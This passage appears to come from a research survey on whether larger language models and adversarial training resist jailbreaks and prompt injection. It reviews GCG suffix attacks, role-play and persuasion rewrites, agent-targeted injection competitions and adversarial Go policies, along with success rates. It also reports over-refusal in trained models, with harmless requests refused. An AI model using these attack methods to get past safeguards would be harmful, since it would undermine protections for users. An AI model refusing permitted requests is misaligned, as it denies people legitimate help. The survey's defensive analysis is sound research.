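| Attack | What it adds | Cost | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 10 tokens, chosen with the model's gradient | 128 trial runs of the model and one gradient computation per step | 2 or 10 |
| RandomToken | 10 random tokens | One run per attempt | Up to 1,280 |
| BEAST | 25 tokens proposed by a separate small model | Runs on a few candidate suffixes per step | 25 |

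Ten steps of GCG therefore take about as many runs as the full random search.

### Size without safety training

On film reviews, the GCG attack's success rate fell from nearly 100% on the smallest Pythia models to under 20% on the largest. On spam it rose over part of the size range, and model size made no difference on the word-length task. The effect of size can therefore depend on the task, even with the same models and the same attack.

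Chance also has a large effect on robustness. In an earlier version of the study, *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, Howe, Zając and colleagues (2024) trained spam and review classifiers from several snapshots of each Pythia model, taken from the last 3% of its original training. Differences in robustness between snapshots of the same model could outweigh the effect of doubling the model's size, and sometimes of increasing it tenfold. Howe and colleagues suggest that training can end at many solutions that are about equally accurate on ordinary inputs, only some of which withstand attacks. Nothing in ordinary training favours the robust solutions, much as with the two-layer networks of Vardi and colleagues.

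Other model families give equally mixed results. *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025) found that attack success fell with size in BERT and RoBERTa, two families of older models, but rose in GPT-2. The average success rates were all between 42% and 47%, so size mattered little. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) attacked three reward models (models that score how good an answer is) with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Their developer had trained them on the same kind of data, apparently without including attacks. The 3-billion-parameter model was generally the most robust, but attacks that insert a sentence succeeded more often on larger models.

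The refusal task is the exception. Larger Qwen2.5 Instruct models were consistently harder to attack, probably because of their safety training. That training teaches them to refuse harmful requests, which is the behaviour under attack, whereas a spam filter learns nothing about adversarial suffixes unless it is trained on them. If larger models learn more from the same safety examples, robustness should rise with size. This explanation fits the adversarial training results below, but the experiment doesn't prove it, because it includes no Instruct models without safety training. Larger models also did better on this task before any attack, so part of the trend may be better refusal in general.

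### What a larger model costs to attack

More attack compute helped the attacker at every size. If ρ is the attack success rate and κ is the compute spent on the attack, the results roughly follow

$$\log_{10}\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}=a\,\log_{10}\kappa+b$$

where a and b are constants fitted to each model. The constant a measures how much an attacker gains from extra compute. Take an attack that succeeds 1% of the time. With a = 0.5, a hundred times the compute raises the success rate to about 9%. With a = 0.25, it raises it to only about 3%.

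Under GCG, *a* was usually smaller for larger Pythia models on the spam, review and conversation tasks, and hardly changed with size on the other two. There were exceptions under the other attacks, such as BEAST on spam, where *a* grew with size.

Attacking a larger model also takes more compute simply because every step of the attack runs the model. We can remove this effect by counting steps instead of FLOPs, or by dividing the attack's compute by the model's pretraining compute. Larger Pythia models still took more steps to break, but Qwen2.5 models of different sizes took similar numbers of steps.

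The same distinction matters in *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026), a later study that attacked Qwen2.5 Instruct chat models of three sizes with 200 harmful requests. It used three kinds of attack: an attacker model that keeps rewriting the request, a set of templates such as role-play framings, and GCG. Each attack had up to ten steps, and another language model judged whether it had worked. The last two columns give the average compute, in trillions of FLOPs, at which half the requests had succeeded.

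| Parameters | GCG success | Rewriting success | Template success | GCG compute | Template compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 99% | 99% | 99% | 20.0 | 8.2 |
| 3 billion | 81% | 97% | 98% | 173.7 | 13.4 |
| 7 billion | 73% | 97% | 94% | 399.7 | 22.8 |

Ehghaghi and colleagues emphasise that GCG needed 20 times as much compute on the largest model as on the smallest, while the templates needed only 2.8 times as much. Much of this contrast comes from how compute is counted. The largest model has about 15 times as many parameters as the smallest, and nearly all of GCG's compute goes into running the target model, so most of the twentyfold increase comes from the extra compute in each step. The template figure includes the judge, which uses the same amount of compute whatever the size of the target.

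The success rates are a better guide because every attack had the same number of steps. They show a real gain in robustness against GCG but very little against the attacks that need less compute, which an attacker could use instead.

Training mattered more than size in some of their other comparisons. They tested one 8-billion-parameter model after successive stages of post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. Templates succeeded on 50% of requests after the first stage and 90% after the last. They also compared a 4-billion-parameter model with a version that had extra safety training on harmful prompts in ordinary language. The extra training lowered rewriting's success rate from 98% to 75%, but GCG's rose from 36% to 67%.

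### Adversarial training in rounds

Howe and colleagues adversarially trained Pythia models of all sizes and Qwen2.5 models of up to 7 billion parameters. They started from the finished classifiers and repeated these steps:

1. Attack 200 training examples using the current model, and add the results to a pool.
2. Draw 1,000 examples, at most 800 of them from the pool and the rest from the unaltered training set. Prefer attacked examples that are recent or that the model gets badly wrong.
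3. Train the model on these examples with their correct labels.
4. Start the next round with a stronger attack. GCG's steps rise from 8 to 64 over the whole run.

On several tasks, attack success fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds, by which point the pool held only 1,000 attacked examples. More rounds brought it below 5% at every model size. Accuracy on unaltered inputs usually stayed the same or improved.

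This counts against claim (a), that no small model can be robust, at least for this threat model. On spam, even the smallest Pythia model ended with an attack success rate under 5% and an accuracy above 85%, so its robust accuracy was about 80% or more. That is higher than any CIFAR-10 network has reached, but the task is easier. The attacker can't change the email itself, and a model could succeed by ignoring strange text at the end. The figure holds only for attacks about as strong as those used in training.

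Larger models needed fewer rounds, and so fewer attacked examples, to reach a given level of robustness. They also needed more FLOPs, because the compute used in each round is proportional to the model's size. A model with 12 times as many parameters would have to reach the same robustness in a twelfth of the rounds to match the smaller model's compute, and the reduction in rounds was smaller than that. A larger model is therefore more efficient when attacked examples are scarce, as when people write the attacks by hand, while a smaller one is more efficient when compute is the main constraint, as when a program generates them.

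Nearly all the compute in adversarial training goes into finding the attacks. In the first round, 200 attacks of 8 steps, with 128 trial runs per step, take about 205,000 runs of the model. Training on 1,000 examples takes only as much compute as about 3,000 runs, since training on one example takes roughly three times as much compute as a run. A more efficient way to find attacks would therefore greatly reduce the total compute.

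Large models did not gain more from adversarial training than small ones. Where they started more robust, as in Pythia, they kept their lead without increasing it. In Qwen2.5, the sizes ended up closer in robustness. The paper's 2024 version suggested a larger advantage for large models, because they levelled off at higher robustness than small ones after 30 rounds. However, all sizes trained for the same number of rounds, so the small models used far less compute. In the later version, the smallest model trained for 60 rounds and the largest for 5.

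### Attacks outside the training set

A deployed model will face attacks that its developer didn't train it on. Training against GCG made models of every size tested more robust to a GCG attack with twice as many steps, and to BEAST, a weaker attack. Model size didn't affect the transfer to BEAST.

Models had more trouble generalizing from a weak attack to a strong one. After training on random suffixes, GCG's success rate against small Pythia models fell from above 95% to below 75%, and larger models improved less. In 2024, Howe and colleagues had reported the opposite, that only the larger models seemed to benefit, and had suggested that these models learn an abstract rule such as ignoring a suspicious ending. They now suspect that small models rely on simpler cues, so random suffixes are enough to teach them something useful. Because this finding reversed between two versions of the same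 study, it is weak evidence about much larger models.

The location of the attack made the biggest difference. All the training attacks were at the end of the text. When Howe and colleagues moved the ten attack tokens to a point 90% of the way through, large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. This is the best evidence in the study that size helps a model generalise to new attacks. But when they put the tokens at the beginning, the training did not reliably protect models of any size.

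The prefix result comes from a single run per model because the attack takes a lot of compute. It still shows how narrow the learned defence can be, since the attacker used the same method and number of tokens. Adding prefixes to the training attacks would probably help, but the developer would have to anticipate each variant. Claim (c), that a large model is robust once adversarially trained, therefore fails here for models of up to 11.6 billion parameters, unless it covers only the kind of attack used in training.

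### Attack against defence

Both sides can buy more compute, so Howe and colleagues also compared how much each gains from it. They plotted the compute spent on adversarial training against the compute an attacker then needs for a 2% success rate on a single input. Both axes are logarithmic, and each model size has its own line. A straight line with slope s means that

$$A = c\,T^{\,s}$$

where T is the training compute, A is the attacker's compute and c is a constant for that model.

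All the slopes were below 1. If the slope is 0.5 and the defender doubles the training compute, the attacker needs about 1.4 times as much compute as before to succeed 2% of the time. An attacker who previously had just enough compute and also doubles it will therefore succeed more than 2% of the time. To double the compute the attacker needs, the defender would have to quadruple the training compute. The slopes were even less favourable to the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training.

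Defence can still be worthwhile when the slope is below 1, because the developer does adversarial training once and it protects every later use of the model, whereas the attacker has to run the attack again for each input. At a 2% success rate, the attacker also has to try about 50 inputs for one success.

The lines for larger models lay further up and to the left, so the attacker needed more compute to counter the same amount of training compute. Howe and colleagues infer that if this trend continues as models grow, attacking will eventually take more compute than defending.

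In raw FLOPs, however, larger models would show some improvement even if size gave no protection at all. If a model 100 times as large needed the same number of training rounds and broke after the same number of attack steps, training it and attacking it would each take 100 times as much compute. With a slope of 0.5, using 100 times as much compute to train the small model would increase the compute needed to attack it only tenfold. The large model's line would therefore be ten times higher, even though the model takes no more steps to break.

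The ratio of attack compute to defence compute hasn't changed in this example, so growth of this kind would never make attack take more compute than defence. That would require larger models to need fewer rounds of adversarial training or withstand more attack steps. Howe and colleagues also show attack and defence compute as shares of pretraining compute, which removes the artefact for Pythia. Larger Pythia models should still have an advantage on that scale, since they need fewer rounds and, at least before adversarial training, withstand more attack steps. The evidence for an advantage is weaker for Qwen2.5, where size made little difference to the number of steps.

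The forecast also assumes that attackers keep using compute to run the large model. They can avoid much of this by optimising a suffix on a small model and reusing it on the large one. Ehghaghi and colleagues optimised suffixes on a model with 0.5 billion parameters, and these worked on 15% of harmful requests to a model with 8 billion. More optimisation steps on the small model soon stopped helping. But the compute this method needs doesn't grow with the size of the target model, and the number of templates an attacker has to try grows little, if at all.

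There is some evidence that larger models make better use of adversarial training, but little evidence that this would give the defender an advantage over an attacker who can choose the method. The trend lines also come from classifiers facing ten-token attacks. Howe and colleagues note that generating training attacks with less compute could make the slopes more favourable to the defender.

### Cheaper adversarial training for chat models

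Methods of this kind already exist for chat models. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) uses a training attack that shifts these numbers directly, within a small distance, instead of searching for new tokens. Ten gradient steps are enough to find a damaging shift. The shifted embeddings usually don't match any text that a person could type. Training then makes a refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely. One version also trains on ordinary conversations to keep the model useful.

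The other version needed 299 times less compute than R2D2, an earlier method that trains on GCG suffixes. Xhonneux and colleagues tested their methods on five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, and robustness to shifted embeddings generally carried over to attacks made of real text. One model with 3.8 billion parameters resisted every attack in their main tests, which used 40 harmful requests. The models came from different developers, so the results can't isolate the effect of size. The researchers didn't have enough compute to test models with 70 billion parameters or more.

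*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) partly explains the carry-over. It derives an upper bound on a simplified transformer's error under text attacks, and the bound falls as the shifts allowed in training get larger.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, also perturb the activations, the numbers a model computes in its inner layers. On a model with 7 billion parameters, their method took 9 times the compute of ordinary refusal training, while R2D2 took 6,558 times. The model trained with their method was about as robust as the R2D2 model, or more robust, against every attack they tried except GCG, which R2D2 uses in training. Against GCG, the two were close. They still found prompts by hand that broke a model trained with their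 method.

These savings would move the defender's line far to the left in a plot like Howe and colleagues'. But nobody has measured the line's slope for such methods over a wide range of model sizes, so the long-run balance between attackers and defenders is unknown.

### Larger chat models

*MixAT* (2025) extends adversarial training to Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. The method rewrites a harmful request using one of 40 persuasion strategies and then shifts the embeddings of the rewritten text. The evaluation counts a request as broken if any of several attacks succeeds, one of which is sending the request unchanged. This measure is closer to a worst case than the success rate of a single attack. The table gives the share of 40 requests that were broken.

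| Training | 14 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 100% | 100% |
| Shifted embeddings only | 92.5% | 82.5% |
| Rewritten requests only | 85% | 100% |
| Both combined | 15% | 7.5% |

Without adversarial training, the larger model was no safer than the smaller one, even though both had ordinary safety training. This is direct evidence against claim (b), that a large model is robust with no further measures. It also limits what we can conclude from the trend in the Instruct models, because size can lower the success rate of one attack at a fixed number of steps even when some attack still succeeds on every request.

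After the combined training, the larger model did better by only three requests out of 40, which could easily be chance. The choice of training attack mattered far more than model size, since either half of the method alone left most requests open to at least one attack at both sizes. Computing time for training cost about $30 for the smaller model and $53 for the larger, so cost rose slightly less than in proportion to size.

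Some of the robustness came from refusing too much. Of 250 harmless requests designed to look suspicious, the model with 14 billion parameters went from answering 99% to 40%, and the larger one from 99% to 47%. A model that refused everything would score perfectly against jailbreaks, so comparisons of robustness across sizes need to hold helpfulness fixed, which this one did not do.

Xhonneux and colleagues found that the R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story", because its harmful training examples were phrased as commands, but answered harmful requests that were phrased politely. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, report that adversarially trained models still fail when an attacker translates a request or puts it in the past tense. They argue that training covers too little of the range of possible prompts. *Target-free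 Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) makes a similar criticism of training on perturbed activations, where the attacks produce only a narrow range of behaviour. These failures resemble the prefix result in classifiers, and it isn't obvious that more parameters fix them.

### Scaling up the attacker

Developers can widen the range of training attacks by training a second model to invent them. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) found that a defender became safer when the attacker kept learning alongside it than when the attacks were fixed, with gains across several model families and sizes. The attacker's size may matter too. In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter defender became more robust when it trained against a 14-billion-parameter attacker than against a 7-billion-parameter one.

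OpenAI has used this approach at a much larger scale. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker with about as much compute as the company uses for the reinforcement learning stage of its production models. The attacker's main task was prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page or an email. It could alter only one such item, could test drafts on the agent a limited number of times, and received a reward if the agent obeyed. OpenAI then used the resulting attacks to train GPT-5.6.

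In a simulated exercise that the company had kept out of training, the attacker's success rate fell with each model generation, to below 4% for GPT-5.6. On harder tests, which included the strongest attacks and whole types of task held back from training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks. Some of the remaining failures are errors in the tests, but Wallace and colleagues write that robustness "remains far from solved".

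These results can't isolate the effect of size, because each generation also had new data and stronger training attacks. They do show that a very capable model can gain a lot from adversarial training and still fail often on attacks it hasn't seen. The low figure was measured with the same attacker that supplied the training attacks, so a different attacker might find more weaknesses.

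## Comparisons of released models and systems

The controlled experiments on language models stop at 32 billion parameters. Evidence about larger models comes mostly from comparing models that companies have released, which differ in many ways besides size.

### What a correlation across models can show

Researchers often summarise these comparisons with Spearman's rank correlation, ρ. They rank the models once by size and once by attack success rate, which in jailbreak studies usually means the share of harmful requests that the model answers. ρ is 1 if the two orders match exactly, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. A negative ρ means that larger models tend to be harder to attack.

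A correlation between size and robustness across released models may be due to other differences between them, such as safety training. Suppose one company releases models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, and attacks succeed on 60% of requests to either. Another company has better safety training and releases models with 30 and 70 billion parameters, where attacks succeed on 20%. Size and attack success are strongly negatively correlated across the four models, although size makes no difference within either company's range.

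Knowing which provider made a model helps predict how vulnerable it is to jailbreaks. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) collected responses from 82 models by 24 providers and tried to predict how often attacks would succeed on a new model. One baseline was the average attack success rate for the same provider's other models. Their method needed the new model's answers to as many as five test prompts to beat that baseline.

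Comparing models within one family removes the differences between makers, but the models may still differ in more than size. A company may train its larger models on more data, or make its small model by distilling the large one.

The attack success rate of a single model can also change with its system prompt, the standing instruction it receives before a conversation. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) kept the attack prompts fixed and changed only the system prompt, using instructions that described a personality and had nothing to do with safety. One attack's success rate on a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters rose from 2% to 58% when the instruction described a conscientious personality. Another attack's success rate on a Llama 3.1 model fell from 54% to as low as 2%. A ranking of models by robustness could therefore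 depend on the system prompt used.

### Early tests within model families

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, avoided some of these problems by testing models that their own company, Anthropic, had built. The models had 2.7, 13 or 52 billion parameters and came in four versions:

- a plain language model with one example conversation in its prompt
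- the same model with 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour
- a version that wrote 16 answers and kept those that a separate scoring model rated least harmful
- a version trained by reinforcement learning to get high ratings from that kind of scoring model, which had itself learned from human judgements.

Crowdworkers held 38,961 conversations in which they tried to make four versions of a model, each tested at different sizes, say something harmful. According to the scoring model, the version trained by reinforcement learning became harder to attack as size increased, while the other three showed a flat trend.

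The crowdworkers also rated their own success from 0 to 4, and these ratings showed no clear trend with size for any version. So the one positive result appeared only on the kind of score that the model was trained to maximise. Larger models may be safer, or they may just be better at getting high scores. The human ratings can't settle this, because people often disagreed about what counted as a successful attack. Their agreement was 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

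If the gain was real, it fits the trend in Howe and colleagues' Instruct models, where size also helped after training on the behaviour under attack. But the smallest model that chose among 16 answers did about as well as the largest one trained by reinforcement learning. The two methods scored the same at 52 billion parameters, and the score from choosing among answers hardly changed with size. Ganguli and colleagues note that the answers chosen this way tended to be harmless because they were evasive.

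*HarmBench* (2024) compared 33 models under 18 attack methods and found no correlation between size and robustness within six families of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Differences between families were much larger, which suggests that training data and methods matter more than size. For example, GCG, a gradient-based suffix attack, succeeded on 31.8% of requests to the Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion parameters and 30.2% with 13 billion. It succeeded on only 5.9% of requests to another 7-billion-parameter model trained with R2D2, an adversarial training method that uses GCG suffixes.

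Requests for copyrighted text were an exception, with attacks succeeding more often on the largest models. These attacks counted as successful only if the model reproduced the text, which small models may have been unable to do. For other requests, a clear attempt counted even if the answer was wrong. Without the second rule, a small model could seem safer than a large one only because it was less able to answer correctly.

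### Fifty-nine small models

Incompetence explains much of the apparent robustness of very small models. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 59 models from 15 families, with 135 million to 5 billion parameters, using 70 harmful questions and 12 methods, including asking directly. Model size had almost no correlation with the average attack success rate (ρ = +0.11, not statistically significant).

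Larger models tended to do worse against two attacks, AutoDAN and SimpleAdaptive. The correlation between model size and attack success was +0.44 for AutoDAN and +0.50 for SimpleAdaptive. Both attacks put the harmful question inside a long, mostly readable prompt, which a model has to understand before it can be misled. Larger models follow instructions better, so they are more likely to do what the prompt asks.

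The Qwen3 family shows both effects. Wang and colleagues added the family's 14-billion-parameter model for comparison with the small ones. The table gives attack success rates, and the last column gives the average across all 12 methods.

| Parameters | Direct question | AutoDAN | SimpleAdaptive | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 36% | 49% | 41% | 45% |
| 1.7 billion | 24% | 70% | 60% | 50% |
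| 4 billion | 23% | 49% | 70% | 41% |
| 14 billion | 20% | 10% | 96% | 41% |

The larger models in this family refused direct questions more often but were much more vulnerable to SimpleAdaptive. AutoDAN's success rate showed no steady trend with size and was lowest on the largest model, so the correlation across all 59 models doesn't hold in every family. Averaging over attacks hides these differences.

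In the SmolLM2 family, the AutoDAN jailbreak's success rate rose from 0% at 135 million parameters to 34% at 360 million and 61% at 1.7 billion. The smallest model still answered 47% of the harmful questions when asked directly, so AutoDAN probably failed because the model lost track of the question inside the longer prompt. Wang and colleagues checked this explanation by scoring how relevant the answers were to the request. The families that seemed to resist complex attacks gave the least relevant answers.

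The results for the amount of training text differed from those for size. Models trained on more tokens were harder to break with direct questions (ρ = −0.49) and with one of the simpler suffix attacks (ρ = −0.52). They were no harder to break with SimpleAdaptive or with an attack that builds up over several turns of conversation. Wang and colleagues suggest that models trained on more text are less easily confused by strange inputs. But these models also tend to be newer and to come from companies with larger budgets, so better safety training could explain the correlations.

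Models of the same size could differ widely in robustness. Seven versions of TinyLlama, all with 1.1 billion parameters, had average attack success rates between 26% and 59%. The rate for a 2-billion-parameter version of MiniCPM rose from 42% to 61% after an extra training stage that taught it which of two answers people prefer. Both gaps are larger than the difference in average rate between any two of the four sizes of Qwen3.

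The significance tests treat the 59 models as independent, but many are closely related, so the models provide less evidence for the correlations than 59 independent ones would.

### Seven models

A smaller study found a correlation in the opposite direction. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, sent 250 harmful prompts to each of seven models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Larger models tended to be more robust (ρ = −0.64, p = 0.12). If size and robustness were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong would still appear in about one in eight such studies.

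Niloy and Rahaman correctly conclude that size does not significantly predict robustness, but this doesn't mean that size has no effect. With seven models, a rank correlation has to be about 0.79 or stronger to be significant at the usual 5% level, whereas about 0.26 is enough with 59 models. A rough 95% interval for the correlation runs from −0.94 to +0.22, so the data are compatible with anything from a very strong benefit from size to a slight harm.

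The result also depends on what counts as a successful attack. The main measure includes answers that gave some harmful content with heavy caveats. If we count only answers rated fully harmful, the correlation calculated from the study's attack success rates changes from negative to about +0.3. The judge was the largest of the seven language models under test, and nobody has yet validated its ratings against human ones.

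An earlier judge, which searched for standard refusal phrases, recognised only straight apostrophes, so it counted refusals written with curly ones as successful attacks. The measured success rate of attacks on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters was 40.8% under that judge and 18.4% under the newer one.

### A public competition to attack AI agents

Apart from Ganguli and colleagues' crowdworkers, the attackers in these studies followed fixed methods, whereas people can change their approach when an attack fails. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a month-long competition in which almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models from companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. Each model acted as an agent with simulated tools, such as access to medical records or an online shop. Participants won prizes for making the agents break their rules. The UK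 AI Security Institute was a sponsor and coordinated the judging with its US counterpart.

Participants made about 1.8 million attack attempts, of which more than 62,000 succeeded. They repeatedly induced every kind of rule violation in every model. Attacks hidden in material the agent read succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the conversation.

The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them on 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. The attacks succeeded on 20% to 60% of target behaviours with one attempt per behaviour, and on close to 100% with ten attempts for most models.

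Models that scored higher on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions used to measure capability, did somewhat better against attacks developed on other models. But the relationship was weak, and individual models often did not fit it. GPT-4.5 is about ten times as large as GPT-4o and scores higher on capability tests, but was not correspondingly more robust. Two smaller OpenAI models, o3-mini and o4-mini, have similar capabilities but differed substantially in robustness.

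One attack template worked on 58% of target behaviours with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and on 45% with the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. The larger model was more robust to it, but a template that works on almost half of the behaviours is still very useful to an attacker.

The competition is good evidence against claim (b), that a large model is robust with no further measures. The models included some of the largest available in early 2025, and all of them failed despite safety training. The competition is weaker evidence about the effect of size. Participants learned as it went on, so models that joined late faced more experienced attackers. The organisers mention this as a possible reason for the high attack success rate on OpenAI's o3. They also found that models from the same provider tended to share weaknesses, so the 22 models provide fewer than 22 independent observations.

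### The argument that size alone cannot fix safety training

There are theoretical reasons to expect larger models to remain vulnerable. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) attributes jailbreaks to two problems with safety training.

One weakness that attackers can exploit is a conflict between training goals. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. An attacker can write a prompt where refusing would mean breaking a harmless-looking instruction or producing a very unlikely continuation. Wei and colleagues argue that this weakness comes from the training objective, which stays the same when the model grows.

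A standard formula makes this more precise. Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually rewards good answers and penalises the model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. If training reaches the exact optimum of these two terms, then for any harmful answer and any refusal,

$$\frac{\pi(\text{harmful})}{\pi(\text{refusal})}=\frac{\pi_0(\text{harmful})}{\pi_0(\text{refusal})}\;e^{-\Delta/\beta}$$

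Here π₀ is the probability before this training and π the probability after it. Δ is the extra reward for refusing, and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from π₀. If Δ/β is 10, training divides the odds of a harmful answer by about 22,000. On a prompt where the odds were 9 to 1 in favour of the harmful answer, the trained model almost always refuses. But if an attacker finds a prompt where they were a million to 1 in favour, they are still about 45 to 1 in favour after training.

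The formula doesn't include the number of parameters, but a larger model could change the quantities it does include. It might recognise more prompts as harmful, which would raise Δ, or start from less extreme odds. So the argument shows that a conflict can persist at any model size, but not that larger models fail as often as smaller ones.

A model's abilities can extend beyond what its safety training covers, because pretraining includes far more kinds of text. If a harmful request comes in an unusual form that the model can read but its safety training didn't cover, the model may answer it instead of refusing. A larger model can read more of these forms, so its safety training has to cover more of them.

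Wei and colleagues compared GPT-4 with the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo. Disguising harmful requests worked for 34% of them on GPT-4 but only 3% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which mostly didn't understand the disguised requests. A role-play attack did the opposite, succeeding 75% of the time on GPT-4 and 97% on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Size therefore changed how well each attack worked. When an attacker could choose the best of 28 attacks for each of 32 requests, every request succeeded on both models.

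OpenAI reported that GPT-4 answered requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5, but that figure comes from ordinary requests, so it is much closer to a measure of average-case robustness than of worst-case robustness. Anthropic's Claude v1.3 shows how the two can differ. It resisted every role-play attack, probably because Anthropic had trained it to, but failed on all 32 requests when the attacker could choose the attack.

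Wei and colleagues conclude that safeguards must be as sophisticated as the model they protect. A small filter that can't read a disguised request, for example, won't block it. On this view, a developer who makes a model more capable also has to extend its safety training and filters, but the conclusion doesn't favour small models. Their account of the causes is partly a hypothesis, because they couldn't see how OpenAI and Anthropic had trained the models.

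### The gap between attacker and target

A more optimistic argument is that a model smarter than its attacker may recognise what the attacker is trying to do. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* with more than 600 pairs of language models, one attacking and one defending. They first removed the attacking models' safety training so that those models would cooperate. The attackers then used persuasion, role-play and similar methods to try to get the defenders to comply with 50 harmful requests, with up to 25 attempts at each.

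Capability here means the score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. If a is the attacker's score and t the target's, both between 0 and 1, then the gap is

$$\delta=\log\frac{a}{1-a}-\log\frac{t}{1-t}$$

For each target, Panfilov and colleagues fitted the attack success rate p with

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=k\,\delta+b$$

The typical values were k = 1.73 and b = −0.79. With these values, an attacker as capable as its target succeeds on about 31% of requests. If the attacker scores 80% and the target scores 62%, the attacker succeeds on 68% of requests. If they swap roles, the success rate falls to 9%.

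Panfilov and colleagues predict that human testers will become less effective as models become more capable than they are. They assign a human an MMLU-Pro score of 89.8%, and the formula predicts that this human would have an 11% success rate against a model that scores 95%. This prediction assumes that a test score measures how well people can manipulate a model, and that people will use methods no better than those in the experiment.

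More capable models were also better attackers, and anyone can download a capable open model and remove its safety training. If attackers and targets improve at the same rate on this scale, δ and the formula's predicted attack success rate stay constant, so defenders gain no advantage.

It is also uncertain how much of the effect comes from the target's capability. For any one target, δ changes only because the attacker changes, so each curve mainly shows that better attackers succeed more often. The evidence that more capable targets are harder to attack comes from comparing different released models, which also differ in safety training. Target capability explains 83% of the variation in the highest success rate against each target, but only after leaving out four early Llama models.

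Four models were much more robust than expected from their capability scores. Three were Llama 2 models, which are known to refuse too many harmless requests, and the fourth seems to have had adversarial training. Safety training can therefore outweigh differences in capability, although some of that robustness made the models less useful.

This result is compatible with Wei and colleagues' argument because the attacks differ. A capable target may resist an attacker's attempts to persuade it but still answer a disguised request that a weaker model couldn't read. Panfilov and colleagues also acknowledge that their formula might fail if someone trained a weak model specifically to attack. Such attackers already exist in the game of Go.

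### Go programs

Go is a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones. The strongest programs have played far better than any human for years. Go should be an easy setting for robustness, because an attacker can only make legal moves and the programs train by playing against an opponent. Winning ordinary games also doesn't conflict with winning against an attacker.

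*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2022) describes an adversary that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network but couldn't see its parameters.

The adversary plays Go badly and loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo by getting it to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring, a threat KataGo does not detect. Human experts learned to do the same and beat several leading programs without a computer's help. KataGo examines possible continuations before each move. More search helped it, but the adversary still won 72% of games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move.

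The attacker is generally much weaker at Go than its target, so the capability gap can't predict the outcome when the attacker has trained against one particular opponent.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways to fix the weakness. KataGo's developer had already tried one of them, starting a small share of training games from positions typical of the attack. The resulting network never lost to the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues then trained new adversaries against it.

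Their second defence was nine rounds of adversarial training. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then the adversary against the improved KataGo. The table shows how new adversaries did against both defences. The search column gives the number of positions that KataGo examined per move, and the last column gives the adversary's training compute as a share of KataGo's.

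| Defence | Adversary's win rate | Search | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack positions, network of December 2023 | 91% | 512 | 6% |
| Attack positions, network of May 2024 | 56% | 65,536 | – |
| Nine rounds, final adversary of the series | 42% | 65,536 | 26% |
| Nine rounds, separately trained adversary | 81% | 512 | Under 5% |

The defences made attacks harder, especially when KataGo searched more. But a program far better than any human should not lose half its games to an opponent that plays badly.

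KataGo learned narrowly over the nine rounds. After each round, it usually beat every earlier adversary if it searched at least a little, but the next adversary found another version of the ring attack, with a ring of a different size or different stones inside it. People barely notice these differences and can defend against all the versions in the same way, whereas KataGo had to learn each one separately. Howe and colleagues' text classifiers similarly had trouble when an attack moved to the start of the text.

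The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer to test whether the original design caused the weakness. The new program reached professional strength but lost to the same kind of attack. Tseng and colleagues now suspect that self-play training is the cause. A program that plays only against itself rarely meets an opponent that would exploit its mistakes, so it may never learn to correct them.

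None of these tests varied only the number of parameters, so they can't show whether a much larger network would have learned the general rule. They show that a program can be far stronger than its attackers at the task, train against their attacks, and still lose to new attacks.

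## Longer reasoning in place of larger models

KataGo became harder to beat when it examined more positions per move with the same network. A language model can likewise use more compute on an answer by writing a longer chain of reasoning before it responds. If longer reasoning made models robust, it would be a form of scale that requires neither more parameters nor adversarial training.

### OpenAI's experiments

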